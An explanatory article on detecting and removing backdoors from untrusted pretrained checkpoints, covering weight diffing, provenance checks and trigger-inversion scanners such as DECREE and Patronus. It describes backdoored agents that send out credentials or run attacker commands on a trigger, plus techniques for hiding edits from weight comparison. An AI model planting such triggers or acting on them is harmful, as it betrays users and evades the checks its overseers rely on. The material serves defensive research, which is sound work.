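# Purifying an untrusted pretrained model before building on it

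## What a backdoored checkpoint is and what its user can do

In machine-learning security, purifying a trained model means changing it so that a hidden behaviour somebody planted in it stops working while the model keeps its ordinary abilities. Purification is needed because few people train large models from scratch, since pretraining takes more data and computing power than most users have. *Patronus* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes how users instead download a third party's pretrained model from a public repository such as Hugging Face and adapt it to their own task. The third party, or anyone who edited the model before it reached the repository, may have planted a hidden behaviour in it.

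### Checkpoints, encoders and heads

A neural network turns an input into an output through many layers of arithmetic. The numbers that govern the arithmetic are its weights, which are set by training. The user downloads a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of the weights. Pretraining produces the checkpoint from a very large and general body of data. Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller set of examples from the user's own task. Some publishers release only an adapter, a small set of extra weights that modifies a model the user already has.

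Many pretrained models serve as encoders. An encoder takes an image or a sentence and returns a vector, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers, called the input's representation or embedding. Pretraining gives similar inputs nearby vectors, which makes it easy to build a classifier on top of the encoder. A user who wants to recognise traffic signs runs a few thousand labelled photographs through the encoder and trains a small network, the classification head, to map the resulting vectors to labels. If *f* is the encoder, *h* the head and *x* an image, the classifier computes *h*(*f*(*x*)). The user can keep *f* unchanged and train only *h*, or fine-tune both.

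Generative language models differ slightly because they already come with an output layer that scores possible next words. Their users mostly fine-tune the whole model, train an adapter, or run the model unchanged. In all of these cases, nearly every weight in the final product comes from somebody else.

### Backdoors and triggers

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of an image, a rare phrase, or a particular date. Without the trigger, the model behaves like any other. In a February 2026 post on detecting backdoors in open-weight language models (those whose developers publish the weights), Microsoft noted that ordinary failures in a training pipeline can cause similar behaviour, so such behaviour does not always imply an attacker.

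In October 2026 the security company ProjectDiscovery built a backdoored checkpoint to see how much effort it took. *How abliterated models can get you pwned* describes the result, a modified copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Alibaba's open-weight language model with 7.6 billion parameters. ("Abliterated" models have been edited so that they no longer refuse requests, and they are a popular reason for downloading weights from strangers.) The company connected its copy to Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, which reads a user's project files and runs commands on the user's machine. The agent handled ordinary requests normally, but when the trigger phrase appeared, it sent the project's credentials to a server that the company controlled. The whole experiment cost under $50, and the run that produced the 7B model took about two and a half hours and cost $8.

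ProjectDiscovery then tested the model on 50 prompts with the trigger and 50 without. The backdoor fired on all 50 prompts with the trigger, and the model chose the correct action on all 50 without it. A perfect score on only 50 prompts is still compatible with a true failure rate of about 6%. ProjectDiscovery was also testing a model it had built itself, and the test does not measure how many such models are in circulation. But a few percentage points either way would not change the main point about cost, which is that an attacker needs neither a laboratory nor a pretraining budget.

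A backdoor in an encoder can survive even when the user trains the head on clean data that the attacker never sees. *BadEncoder* (Jia, Liu and Gong, 2021) demonstrates this with an attack that alters a clean encoder *f* into a backdoored one, *f′*. For an ordinary image *x*, *f′*(*x*) stays close to *f*(*x*), so any head works about as well as before. For an image that carries the trigger, *f′* returns a vector close to the one it gives for a reference picture that the attacker chose, such as a photograph of a truck. The user's head correctly learns to label the region around that vector "truck", and so it gives the same label to every image with the trigger. One encoder can pass this defect to every classifier built on it.

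The same pattern appears in text. Zhao and colleagues planted a backdoor in BERT, a language encoder, and compared the representations of sentences with and without the trigger by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and near 0 when they are unrelated. In the clean model, adding the trigger barely changed a sentence's representation (0.97). In the backdoored model, the similarity fell to 0.08, and the representations of sentences that shared a trigger became almost identical (0.99).

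### Attack success rate and clean accuracy

Research on purification uses two numbers to describe a backdoored model. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs, and attack success rate (ASR) is the share of inputs with the trigger on which the model does what the attacker wanted.

Suppose an image classifier has ten classes and a test set of 1,000 images, 100 per class. The attacker wants the classifier to label every image with the trigger "truck". To measure the attack success rate (ASR), the tester excludes the 100 real truck images, adds the trigger to the other 900, and counts how many the classifier labels "truck".

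| Classifier | Ordinary images labelled correctly, of 1,000 | Triggered non-trucks labelled "truck", of 900 |
|---|---|---|
| Built on a clean checkpoint | 760 (clean accuracy 76.0%) | 27 (ASR 3.0%) |
| Built on a backdoored checkpoint | 758 (75.8%) | 891 (99.0%) |
| The backdoored one after purification | 740 (74.0%) | 36 (4.0%) |

Here purification reduced the attack success rate (ASR) from 99% to 4% and lowered clean accuracy by 1.8 points. A classifier with no backdoor makes the same mistake 3% of the time, so the target is about 3% rather than zero, and 4% is close to complete success.

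Counting the real trucks would raise the attack success rate (ASR) even for a clean model. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures in Natural Language Processing Models*, a survey by Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), defines the measure for text classifiers using only inputs that do not already belong to the target class. Jia and colleagues count every triggered test image. By their definition, the clean classifier in the table would score about 10%, since it also correctly labels 76 of the 100 trucks "truck". Their published clean baseline for a ten-class task is 10.38%, against 99.73% for the backdoored encoder. On another of their tasks, reading house numbers, the clean baseline was 37.53% because the target digit was the most common one in the test set. A reader who saw "ASR 38% after purification" without that baseline could mistake a clean model for a backdoored one.

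For models that write text or take actions, the tester has to decide what counts as a successful attack. Cheng and colleagues count an output as a success if it matches or contains the attacker's chosen answer. For agents, which carry out tasks through tools, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues count the tasks in which the agent sends data to the attacker's address (*Malice in Agentland*, 2025). They replace clean accuracy with the share of tasks the agent completes.

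A user cannot detect a backdoor from clean accuracy alone. In the ten-class experiment above, Jia and colleagues measured 76.18% for the classifier on the backdoored encoder and 76.14% for the one on the clean encoder. On house numbers, the backdoored encoder did better by about ten points, which they attributed to the extra training it received during the attack. A user who chose the encoder with the higher score would have chosen the backdoored one. Many users do choose models this way. *SilentCall* (2026), a study of backdoors in agents, assumes a victim who chooses a model on its reported benchmark results and never examines the weights.

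### What the attacker controls and what the user has

A threat model is a statement of what each side can do. For a downloaded checkpoint, researchers mostly agree on it.

Before release, the attacker controls the training data, the training procedure and the weights. Jia and colleagues distinguish a dishonest developer, who trains the model and plants the backdoor, from a third party who alters a clean model and publishes the result. ProjectDiscovery took the second route, which requires fewer resources. After release, the attacker does not see the user's data, cannot influence the user's training, and may not even know what the user is building.

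That ignorance makes the attack less reliable, but using several reference pictures can make up for it. The *BadEncoder* attack works only if the user's finished classifier correctly recognises the attacker's reference picture, and the attacker cannot check this in advance. When Jia and colleagues tried three truck photographs one at a time, ASR was 99.73% with the first, 11.64% with the second and 0.23% with the third. When they used all three together, ASR was 99.24%.

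The defender is the downstream user, who has the complete weights and can inspect or change any of them. They have some clean data for their own task, often not much. They have enough computing power to fine-tune the model but not to pretrain a replacement, which would let them discard the suspect checkpoint. They don't know whether the model has a backdoor or, if it does, what triggers it and what behaviour it sets off. Most suspect checkpoints are presumably clean, so a purification method that seriously damages clean models would do most of its users more harm than good.

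This picture assumes that the attacker has not planned for purification, which favours the user. An adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and designs the backdoor to survive it, is much harder to defend against. A defence that nobody has tested against an adaptive attacker has been shown to work only in the easier case.

The threat model also leaves out malicious code in model files. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* describes model files in Pickle, a format that can run arbitrary code on the user's computer as soon as the user loads the file. Safer file formats and file scanners address that danger, but *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) points out that they do nothing about a backdoor, because a behaviour stored in the weights involves no malicious code.

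### Poisoned weights and poisoned data

A user may download a poisoned checkpoint and adapt it on clean data, or start from a clean checkpoint and adapt it on poisoned data, meaning training examples that somebody has altered to teach the model a backdoor. These situations call for different remedies, but people often confuse them because attackers usually make poisoned checkpoints by training on poisoned data, as ProjectDiscovery did. The situations differ in who trained on the poisoned data, and therefore in what the user still has afterwards. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, also lists backdoor poisoning and model poisoning as separate attacks, and its index files model poisoning under supply-chain attacks.

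Boisvert and colleagues tested poisoned data and poisoned checkpoints on two benchmarks, one for customer-service agents that use software tools and one for agents that navigate websites. On the customer-service benchmark, adding 100 poisoned examples to about 4,000 clean ones produced an attack success rate (ASR) of 97%, while adding 40 had no effect. When they instead poisoned the checkpoint and then fine-tuned it on clean data, ASR stayed at 100% on the web benchmark and above 90% on the customer-service benchmark, where they used up to 5,000 clean examples. The agents got better at their tasks early in that fine-tuning, so their task scores would not have alerted a developer to the backdoor.

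The poisoned checkpoints behind the second result may have had unusually persistent backdoors, because half (customer service) or a quarter (web) of their training data was poisoned, far more than the 2.5% that sufficed in the first experiment. The clean fine-tuning was the ordinary adaptation any user would carry out, whereas fine-tuning meant to break a backdoor uses different settings. Still, it is fair to conclude that a user who simply adapts a model to their task should not expect this to remove the backdoor.

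The remedies differ because the user has a clean checkpoint to return to when the data is poisoned, but not when the checkpoint is. With poisoned data, the user can discard the fine-tuned model, find the bad examples and start again from the original checkpoint. The original can also serve as a trusted reference, meaning weights of the same architecture that there is good reason to think are sound. Finding the bad examples is hard, though. Boisvert and colleagues tried four screening models on their directly poisoned data, and none caught more than 8% of the bad examples. The one that caught the most also flagged half of the harmless customer-service data. With a poisoned checkpoint, inspecting the user's own data doesn't help because nothing is wrong with it, so the user has to remove the backdoor from the weights.

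### Detection, purification and filtering

Detection tests whether a checkpoint contains a backdoor, ideally by recovering the trigger. Purification changes the weights so that the backdoor stops working. Filtering checks each input while the model is in use and rejects those that seem to carry a trigger, without changing the model. Cheng and colleagues group detection and purification as "model inspection" and put filtering under "sample inspection". Detection and purification, which a user can do before building anything on the checkpoint, are the subject here.

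Filtering can help, but it has to continue for as long as the model is in use, and false alarms can make it unusable. Boisvert and colleagues tried a monitor that compares the model's internal activity on each task with a record of normal activity. It caught every triggered task, but it also flagged 97% of the harmless customer-service tasks and all of the harmless web tasks, because the examples used to define normal activity were not similar enough to the real tasks.

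The three can build on one another. Zhao and colleagues first search a language model for its trigger, then use what they find both to block inputs that contain it and to retrain the model against it. Purification can also be done without detection. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) proposes its method, OrthoPurify, as a precaution for users who do not know whether their model is infected, and also tests the method on clean models. On two clean models that answer questions about images and write captions for them, three of the four scores rose slightly. The fourth, question answering with LLaVA-1.5-7B, fell from 71.03 to 66.93. The paper calls the degradation on clean models negligible, which understates a four-point loss. A user would have to weigh that loss against the risk of a backdoor that may not exist. Further testing cannot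 always settle whether it does, because cryptographers have constructed backdoors that no efficient test can find.

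## Checking where the weights came from

A user can settle part of that doubt without running the model, by finding out who published the weights and whether anyone has changed them since. Microsoft and NVIDIA put this step before any testing in their joint guidance on open-weight models, reported by Help Net Security. "No volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves", they write. If a model is unsigned, they advise the organisation to record its integrity as an open risk.

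### Hashes and signatures

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string called a digest. Changing a single bit of the file changes the digest, and nobody knows a practical way to build a different file with the same digest. The user computes the digest of the file they received and compares it with the one the publisher lists. If the file and the listed digest come from the same web page, this catches little more than a damaged download, because an attacker who could replace the file could probably replace the digest too. A digital signature protects against this attack. The publisher signs the file with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but nobody without the private key can forge it.

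Large models arrive as several files, so a publisher signs a manifest that lists each file's digest. In *BadEngram*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) built a verifier that checks the manifest's signature, recomputes every digest, and rejects the model if a file is missing, added or altered. In a test on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open-weight Alibaba model with 176 billion parameters, the verifier accepted the original and rejected a copy the researchers had backdoored.

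A signature protects a model only after signing. Fogel and colleagues point out that the verifier cannot detect a model that was already malicious when the publisher signed it, a model signed with a stolen key, or a change made after the check. A user who finds a valid signature still has to decide whether to trust the signer.

### Finding the base model

Many checkpoints on public repositories are fine-tuned, merged, or quantized versions of existing models (quantizing stores weights at lower precision to save memory). The signer may then be someone the user doesn't know, which makes it more important to identify the base, the model the signer started from. The user can then compare the suspect checkpoint with a trustworthy copy of the base.

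An untrusted model's web page may name its base model, but nobody checks the claim. Hugging Face hosted 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026, according to *modelDNA* (2026), and its field for the base model is optional and often empty. The publisher's name doesn't reliably identify the base model either. Some of NVIDIA's Nemotron releases descend from Alibaba's Qwen, some from Meta's Llama and some from NVIDIA's own weights, according to *Models don't have passports* (Chang, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a study by Cisco and the company VAIL. The study accepts a parent model only if there is official documentation that names it and says how the new model derives from it, verification of the checkpoints, or an authoritative outside analysis.

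Weights can also provide evidence for or against a claimed ancestry, since training leaves structure in them that later changes do not fully erase. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) proposes a lineage score that requires neither data nor running the model. On GPT-2 and some smaller networks, the score perfectly separated fine-tuned, pruned and quantized descendants from independently trained models. It also correctly sorted ten public LLaMA-2 checkpoints into three related and seven unrelated models, which is encouraging, but the test was small.

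A lineage match does not show that a suspect model is safe. ProjectDiscovery's backdoored copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct descends from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and should pass any lineage test. The match does identify the right base model for the next step.

### Subtracting the base from the suspect

The user loads both checkpoints, confirms that they contain the same tensors (the named arrays that hold the weights) in the same shapes, and subtracts each tensor in one from its counterpart in the other. This doesn't need a graphics processor, because it involves only reading files and subtracting numbers.

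If the publisher claims to offer an exact copy, any tensor that differs from the original contradicts the claim. But a user who has the genuine original can simply run it instead. The comparison is therefore useful mainly when the suspect model has an ability that the base lacks. In that case, nearly every tensor will differ for legitimate reasons, so the user has to look at how the changes are distributed.

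Microsoft's advice, which appears in Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, is that legitimate fine-tuning changes weights broadly, whereas an implanted backdoor tends to change a small number of weight vectors by a lot. A weight vector here is the row of numbers that determines what one neuron responds to. For row *i*, the relative change is

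*r*ᵢ = ‖*w*ᵢ(suspect) − *w*ᵢ(base)‖ / ‖*w*ᵢ(base)‖,

where the bars stand for the length of a vector.

Suppose a layer has 12,000 neurons and ordinary fine-tuning might change every row of weights by about 1%, so that the average and largest changes are both about 1%. (The percentages here are invented, and real fine-tuning is less even.) If an attacker instead changes seven rows by 100% and leaves the rest alone, the average change is 7/12,000, or about 0.06%. The backdoored layer is then 17 times closer to the base than the fine-tuned one when measured by average change, but 100 times further away when measured by largest change. A single similarity score for the whole model can therefore be worse than useless, and the user should look at the largest changes in each layer.

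An outlying row is a reason to investigate, but it isn't proof. In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), a control model that had undergone only harmless adaptation also showed weight anomalies.

### Edits that a comparison can find

The best-known example of a concentrated edit is Lazarus, which Microsoft researchers published in November 2026. In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) backdoored three open-weight models by changing fewer than ten neurons in each, without training the models. They picked dormant neurons, whose removal barely affects the model's predictions, and rewrote them to stay inactive until a trigger appeared and then make the model issue a command of the attacker's choice.

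In Nemotron-Terminal-8B, a model for command-line work, editing seven neurons out of more than 12,000 was enough. The edited model predicted the command in at least 98.8% of the recorded sessions that contained the trigger and in none of the others. These rates measure what the model would write next in a recorded session, not how often agents acting freely would succeed. The edit had little effect on benchmark scores. An edited version of a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, completed 37 of 88 terminal tasks, compared with 41 for the original. Each task was attempted only once, so the difference could easily be chance.

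Fogel and colleagues at Pillar Security and Fujitsu put their BadEngram backdoor in the memory module that some recent models include. This module consists of a very large lookup table and a small set of weights that controls how the retrieved values enter the computation. In Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, the researchers changed only the controlling weights, about 0.02% of all parameters. With the trigger, the model complied with 47.8% of the harmful requests from one benchmark and 64.0% from another, versus 0.9% and none without it. The researchers compared the clean and attacked files and found that exactly six tensors differed.

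The six tensors hold 32.8 million weights, far more than seven neurons do. A user would miss this backdoor by searching only the main layers for outlying rows, or by checking the lookup table but not the weights around it, so the comparison has to cover every tensor in the checkpoint.

### Auditing without the original

Zeng and colleagues also tested whether AI agents could spot Lazarus edits without a base to compare against. They gave GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 one checkpoint at a time, with a two-hour limit and no hint of what to look for. The set had 114 edited checkpoints and 103 clean ones.

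Astra flagged 72.8% of the edited checkpoints and only one of the clean ones. It gave no verdict on the other 102 clean checkpoints, so it almost never cleared a model. Opus 5.5 cleared 93.2% of the clean checkpoints, but it also cleared 41.2% of the edited ones and flagged only 56.1% of them.

The researchers then used patterns from the audits and from how Lazarus works to build a conventional statistical detector. It caught 32 of 35 edited checkpoints (91.4%) and wrongly flagged 3 of 31 clean ones (9.7%). That false-alarm rate is a problem if backdoors are rare. If 10 of every 1,000 downloads carried such an edit, the detector would catch about nine of them and also flag about 96 clean models, so fewer than one alarm in ten would be real.

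This may be why Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the Lazarus researchers, told Help Net Security that "reliable detection requires diff'ing against the original, unmodified weights", that is, subtracting them. In ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, Kevin Kirkwood, chief information security officer at the security company Exabeam, objected that Microsoft's article recommended AI auditors without giving operational detection rates, false-positive rates or costs. The research paper does give detection and false-positive rates, so that part of the complaint applies only to the article. He also objected that catching experimental edits does not show that a scanner would catch an attacker who designs around it. That objection still holds, since every edited checkpoint in the test was a variant of one technique applied to three base models.

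### How an attacker can hide from a comparison

An attacker who plants a backdoor by training the model, as ProjectDiscovery did, may change the weights about as broadly as an honest developer does, in which case looking for a few outlying rows is the wrong test. Some methods instead try to interpret the difference between the two models. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) translates the weight difference into words from the model's vocabulary. Its best method put a word naming the backdoor among the top ten words in 11 of 12 settings.

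They also found ways to defeat the row-by-row subtraction. The neurons in a layer have no natural order, so an attacker can shuffle them, along with their connections, without changing what the model computes. The subtraction then compares unrelated neurons, and the mismatches hide the backdoor. Training only certain layers also hid the backdoor.

Methods that compare the two models' outputs or internal activity still worked in both cases. They failed when the attacker penalised the model during training for giving the backdoor's words any probability on clean inputs, but this penalty did not affect the weight comparison. A user with a base model should therefore run both kinds of comparison, since each works against tricks that defeat the other. These results don't rule out an attacker defeating both by combining all the tricks.

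### When there is nothing to compare with

Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base can't reveal a backdoor that the base already carried, so it is useless if the user suspects the original developer. The subtraction cancels whatever the two models share, so the user sees only the clean fine-tuning and may be reassured. An insider with access to the weights before release could plant such a backdoor without the company's knowledge. Poisoned pretraining data could also introduce one, and Zeng and colleagues cite concurrent work in which such data planted command-running backdoors that survived later clean training.

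Sometimes no clean base exists. An unknown group may have trained an encoder from scratch, or a publisher may have merged several models without saying which. *Watch the Weights* (2025), a method for monitoring fine-tuned models, gives a sense of how much detection suffers without a base. It finds the main directions of change in the weights and flags prompts that cause unusual internal activity along those directions. With the base subtracted, it reports perfect detection on five backdoored models. Using only the suspect model's weights, it still flagged every triggered prompt on two of the models, but only 41%, 7% and 6% on the others, while flagging about 10% of ordinary inputs.

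Other researchers train classifiers to tell clean weights from backdoored ones. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) notes that this is easier when the task uses most of the network's capacity, because little is left to hide a backdoor. Large pretrained models probably have spare capacity, and the dormant neurons that Lazarus exploits are an example of it.

### Choosing what to do next

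A user who finds an unexplained change, or has no base model to subtract, needs other methods, and the choice depends mostly on what they have to work with. A language model's user can at least search for triggers without training data. The Hacker News (2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that needs the model files but no further training or prior knowledge of the backdoor. Whatever the result, Zeng and colleagues advise users to keep credentials out of an agent's reach and to require approval before it takes consequential actions.

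The methods in the rows below can be combined. For instance, a user with both a trusted reference and labelled data can use the methods in both rows.

| What the user has | Methods that remain open | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| The official release, and no need for the suspect's extra abilities | Verify the signature and use the official release instead | Does nothing about a backdoor the developer planted |
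| A trusted reference, and a suspect worth keeping | Compare every tensor; mix the suspect's weights with the reference | Mixing can dilute the abilities that made the suspect worth keeping |
| Clean labelled data and enough compute to fine-tune | Fine-tune with settings meant to disturb a backdoor; prune idle neurons and then fine-tune; re-initialize part of the network and retrain it | Harsher treatment tends to cost more clean accuracy, and a small dataset may not restore it |
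| Clean unlabelled data | Scan an encoder for triggers; find neurons that stay idle on clean inputs and prune them; fine-tune a language model on clean text | Without labels, the user cannot measure clean accuracy on a classification task |
| Compute to run the model, but no data and no reference | Search a language model for its trigger; have an AI agent audit the weights | Misses and false alarms, so a clean result is weak evidence |
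| Almost no compute | Check signatures and lineage; subtract the base if one exists | Can reveal a backdoor but cannot remove it |
| Enough compute and data to pretrain | Train a replacement and discard the suspect | Beyond the means of most users |

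## Scanning an encoder for hidden triggers

A user with no clean base model to subtract can still run the suspect encoder on ordinary images or sentences and search for an input pattern that makes it misbehave. Researchers call this trigger inversion because the search works backwards from a model's behaviour to a trigger that would cause it. They first developed it for classifiers, and that version depends on labels, which an encoder doesn't have.

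### Why scanners for classifiers fail on encoders

A classifier has a fixed list of labels, and the attacker's target is one of them. The scanner Neural Cleanse takes each label in turn and searches for the smallest patch that makes the classifier give that label to any image. If one label needs a much smaller patch than the others, it is probably the attacker's target.

An encoder has no list of output classes for a scanner to check. The user could train a classifier on the encoder and scan that instead, but Feng, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders*, found that this worked only when the classifier's task included the attacker's target. In their test, the attacker's reference picture was a house number "1". They built three classifiers on the backdoored encoder, for house numbers, everyday objects and traffic signs. Neural Cleanse, a scanner that flags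 any classifier with an anomaly score above 2, gave the house-number classifier 2.18 and the other two 1.23 and 1.49. A second scanner, ABS, also caught only the house-number classifier.

Scanners that inspect a classifier can't be used when the user never trains one. For example, CLIP, a model from OpenAI, places images and captions in the same vector space, so a user can label an image by picking the caption with the nearest vector. Another kind of detector learns from thousands of clean and backdoored models. Feng and colleagues point out that one such method needs 2,048 of each, and that a single backdoored encoder can take 48 hours to make. At that rate, making the backdoored encoders would take about 11 years of computing.

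### Collapsed representations

A backdoored encoder places every triggered image near the attacker's reference picture, so the triggered images also end up near one another. Feng and colleagues measured this on 1,024 random images of ten kinds of object. In a clean encoder, the average cosine similarity between the representations of two images was 0.22, and stamping the trigger on all the images raised it only to 0.29. In a backdoored encoder, the average was 0.24 without the trigger and 0.99 with it.

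A user can test an encoder for a backdoor, without labels or knowledge of the attacker's target, by searching for the smallest patch that gives unrelated images nearly the same embedding. In a backdoored encoder a small patch is enough, because the attacker has already trained the encoder to respond this way to a trigger. In a clean encoder the patch has to cover much more of the image.

### DECREE step by step

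Feng and colleagues built this test into a scanner called DECREE, which *BackdoorIDS* (2026) credits as the first method for detecting whether an encoder contains a backdoor. DECREE needs the encoder and some clean images. It uses 1,000 by default, though 50 gave nearly the same result.

The search adjusts a pattern *t*, which holds a colour for every pixel, and a mask *m*, which holds a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel. The mask sets how much of the original pixel the pattern replaces. The stamped version of an image *x* is

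*x′* = (1 − *m*) · *x* + *m* · *t*.

(Feng and colleagues define the mask the other way round, as the share of the original that remains. They then minimise it, which would mean replacing the whole image, so the definition here is the one that fits their procedure.)

The scanner starts from a random mask and pattern, stamps them on a batch of *N* images, runs the batch through the encoder *f*, and computes

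*L* = −(1/*N*²) Σ cos( *f*(*x′*ₚ), *f*(*x′*_q) ),

where the sum covers every pair of images *p* and *q* in the batch. If all the vectors point the same way, *L* is −1. The scanner then adjusts *m* and *t* step by step to solve

minimise ‖*m*‖₁ subject to *L* < −0.99,

where ‖*m*‖₁ is the sum of the mask's values. In words, it looks for the smallest patch that keeps the average similarity above 0.99.

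A mask of a given size means more on a small image than on a large one, so DECREE divides by the largest sum of values that an input image could have:

PL¹ = ‖*m*‖₁ / ‖*x̂*‖₁,

where *x̂* is the image with that largest sum. If PL¹ is below 0.1, DECREE flags the encoder.

For example, a 32 by 32 colour image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. If each value runs from 0 to 1, the largest possible sum is 3,072. For a group of encoders that Feng and colleagues backdoored with the *BadEncoder* attack, the search ended with an average mask size of 171.65. Dividing this by 3,072 gives 0.056, so DECREE flags them. An encoder with a mask size of 430.08 has a ratio of 0.14 and passes.

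A threshold of 0.1 can catch a trigger that covers more than a tenth of the image. A planted patch covering 19% of the image scored 0.049. Feng and colleagues explain that the encoder learns only part of the trigger, so a smaller patch is enough to set off the collapse. Colour made more difference than size. A white square scored 0.037, while green and purple squares of the same size scored about 0.08, uncomfortably close to the threshold.

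The recovered patch therefore often differs from the attacker's trigger, though it tends to sit in the same corner of the image. Another inversion method, *UNICORN* (2023), also recovered a patch similar to the planted one from an encoder backdoored with *BadEncoder*.

DECREE is cheap to run. On small encoders it took 15 to 20 seconds, whereas training a classifier to scan took over an hour.

### How accurate DECREE was

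Feng and colleagues tested 444 image encoders, 111 clean and 333 backdoored. Some were trained on images alone, and the others were CLIP encoders, trained on images paired with captions. The attacker's target was either a picture or a caption, such as "a photo of a truck". The table totals the results for each type of attack.

| Encoder and attacker's target | Backdoored encoders caught | Clean encoders wrongly flagged | Accuracy |
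|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on images, target a picture | 261 of 261 | 2 of 87 | 99.4% |
| Trained on image–caption pairs, target a picture | 36 of 36 | 0 of 12 | 100% |
| Trained on image–caption pairs, target a caption | 33 of 36 | 0 of 12 | 93.8% |

All three misses came from one setting, where the attacker's captions described the house number "one" and accuracy was 87.5%. Feng and colleagues attribute the misses to caption attacks using many phrasings of the same target, which spreads the triggered images out a little. They note that a slightly higher threshold would have separated the clean and backdoored encoders in this setting. But a real user would not know which kind of attack to expect, and a higher threshold for every encoder would probably flag more clean ones.

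The scan can work without the encoder's pretraining data. Feng and colleagues used images from one collection to scan encoders pretrained on another, and the scores still clearly separated clean encoders from backdoored ones. OpenAI has never published CLIP's training data, so the CLIP results in the table also come from scans without it.

These rates apply to strong backdoors with simple triggers. For attacks with an image as the target, Feng and colleagues kept only encoders with an attack success rate (ASR) of at least 99%, and the standard trigger was a white square in the lower right corner. In smaller tests, they varied the square's colour, position, texture and size, and DECREE detected those versions too.

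### Searching a text encoder

DECREE doesn't handle triggers made of words, because it improves a patch through small changes to pixel values, whereas a word can only be replaced by another word. Patronus, by Zhao and colleagues, adapts trigger inversion to text encoders such as BERT.

Patronus searches for triggers using the model and some clean text. It picks eight random tokens (words or pieces of words) as candidate triggers and inserts each one into a copy of the clean sentences, which gives nine groups including the unaltered one. If the candidates were real triggers, the model's representations of the sentences containing each one would form a separate, tight cluster, far from the clean sentences and from the other clusters.

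The loss measures how close the groups are to this state. For a sentence *i* and another sentence *p* in the same group, it is

−log [ exp(*z*ᵢ · *z*ₚ / 0.5) / Σₐ exp(*z*ᵢ · *z*ₐ / 0.5) ],

where *z* is a sentence's representation scaled to length 1, so that the product of two of them is their cosine similarity, and *a* runs over all the other sentences in every group. The loss is low when a sentence resembles its own group much more than it resembles the rest. Patronus averages it over all the companions *p* and adds up the results for all the sentences.

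To improve a candidate, the search computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the candidate's vector and uses it to roughly score every token in the vocabulary as a replacement. It then tries the five best-scoring replacements for each candidate and keeps the three best combinations as it goes. After each round it sets aside the triggers it has found and starts again, for five rounds by default. A separate mode searches a list of 7,000 whole words, because a trigger such as "heterogenous" is four tokens long, and a search over single tokens could produce combinations that aren't words.

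Patronus then computes two similarities for each candidate. The first compares sentences that contain the candidate with the same sentences without it, and the second compares sentences that contain the candidate with one another. A candidate counts as a trigger if the first is below 0.4 and the second is above 0.9. In one backdoored BERT model, Patronus confirmed the planted token "ak", which scored −0.004 and 0.9999. It rejected the word "housemates", which scored 0.93 and 0.72. In a clean BERT model, no candidate came near either threshold.

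Zhao and colleagues ran Patronus on 436 backdoored models from eight families, and it found at least one trigger in 435. It flagged none of 15 clean models, but with so few tested, the actual false-alarm rate could be as high as about 18%. Searching for every trigger took roughly an hour per model on data-centre GPUs. A faster version that improves one candidate at a time took minutes but found fewer triggers.

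The main weakness is that each search mode mostly finds only its own kind of trigger. When Zhao and colleagues ran the token search on whole-word triggers and the word search on token triggers, Patronus caught only some of the models made with the NeuBA attack and none made with the POR attack. A user therefore has to run both modes, and neither can search for a trigger such as a writing style or a sentence structure. Zhao and colleagues argue that a filter on incoming text would notice a style trigger because it distorts text so heavily. That may be true, but such a filter doesn't help a user decide whether to trust a checkpoint.

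The Patronus paper also tests its search against three attacks modified to evade it. In two of them, the backdoor mostly stopped working. The third made the clusters of different triggers resemble one another and kept the backdoor working under POR, but Patronus still found about 92% of the triggers.

### Cleaning a text encoder with the triggers found

Once Patronus has a list of triggers, it can use them to retrain the model in either of two ways.

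Adversarial fine-tuning suits a user with labelled data for one task. The user copies the training examples, inserts the detected triggers into the copies, keeps the correct labels, and trains on both sets. The model learns to classify a film review correctly even when it contains a trigger. With six triggers and a separate copy of every example for each, the training set becomes seven times as large, so the computation required depends on the size of the task's dataset.

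Adversarial pre-training needs no labels and repairs the encoder itself. It moves the representation of each triggered sentence towards that of the same sentence without the trigger. A second loss term keeps the representations of ordinary sentences close to those from a frozen copy of the original model. The frozen copy also has the backdoor, but this does no harm because the copy processes only clean sentences. On BERT, training used 15 GB of graphics memory and took three passes through the data, at about five and a half minutes each.

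The next table gives results for a BERT model backdoored with one version of POR. The user then fine-tuned it for two tasks, judging whether film reviews are positive and detecting offensive posts.

| Model | Film reviews: ASR | Film reviews: clean accuracy | Offensive posts: ASR | Offensive posts: clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 8.0% | 92.7% | 30.9% | 84.1% |
| Backdoored, no defence | 99.6% | 91.9% | 100% | 84.8% |
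| After adversarial fine-tuning | 10.2% | 91.6% | 31.1% | 85.7% |
| After adversarial pre-training | 9.0% | 91.7% | 45.6% | 84.8% |

The loss of clean accuracy was negligible. Adversarial fine-tuning brought the attack success rate back to about the level of a clean model on both tasks, but adversarial pre-training left it about 15 points too high on offensive posts.

Adversarial pre-training is the better choice for an encoder that the user plans to reuse on other tasks. It left triggered and clean sentences completely mixed, whereas after adversarial fine-tuning the triggered sentences still formed their own clusters. This means the fine-tuned model still detected the trigger and had only learned the right answers for it.

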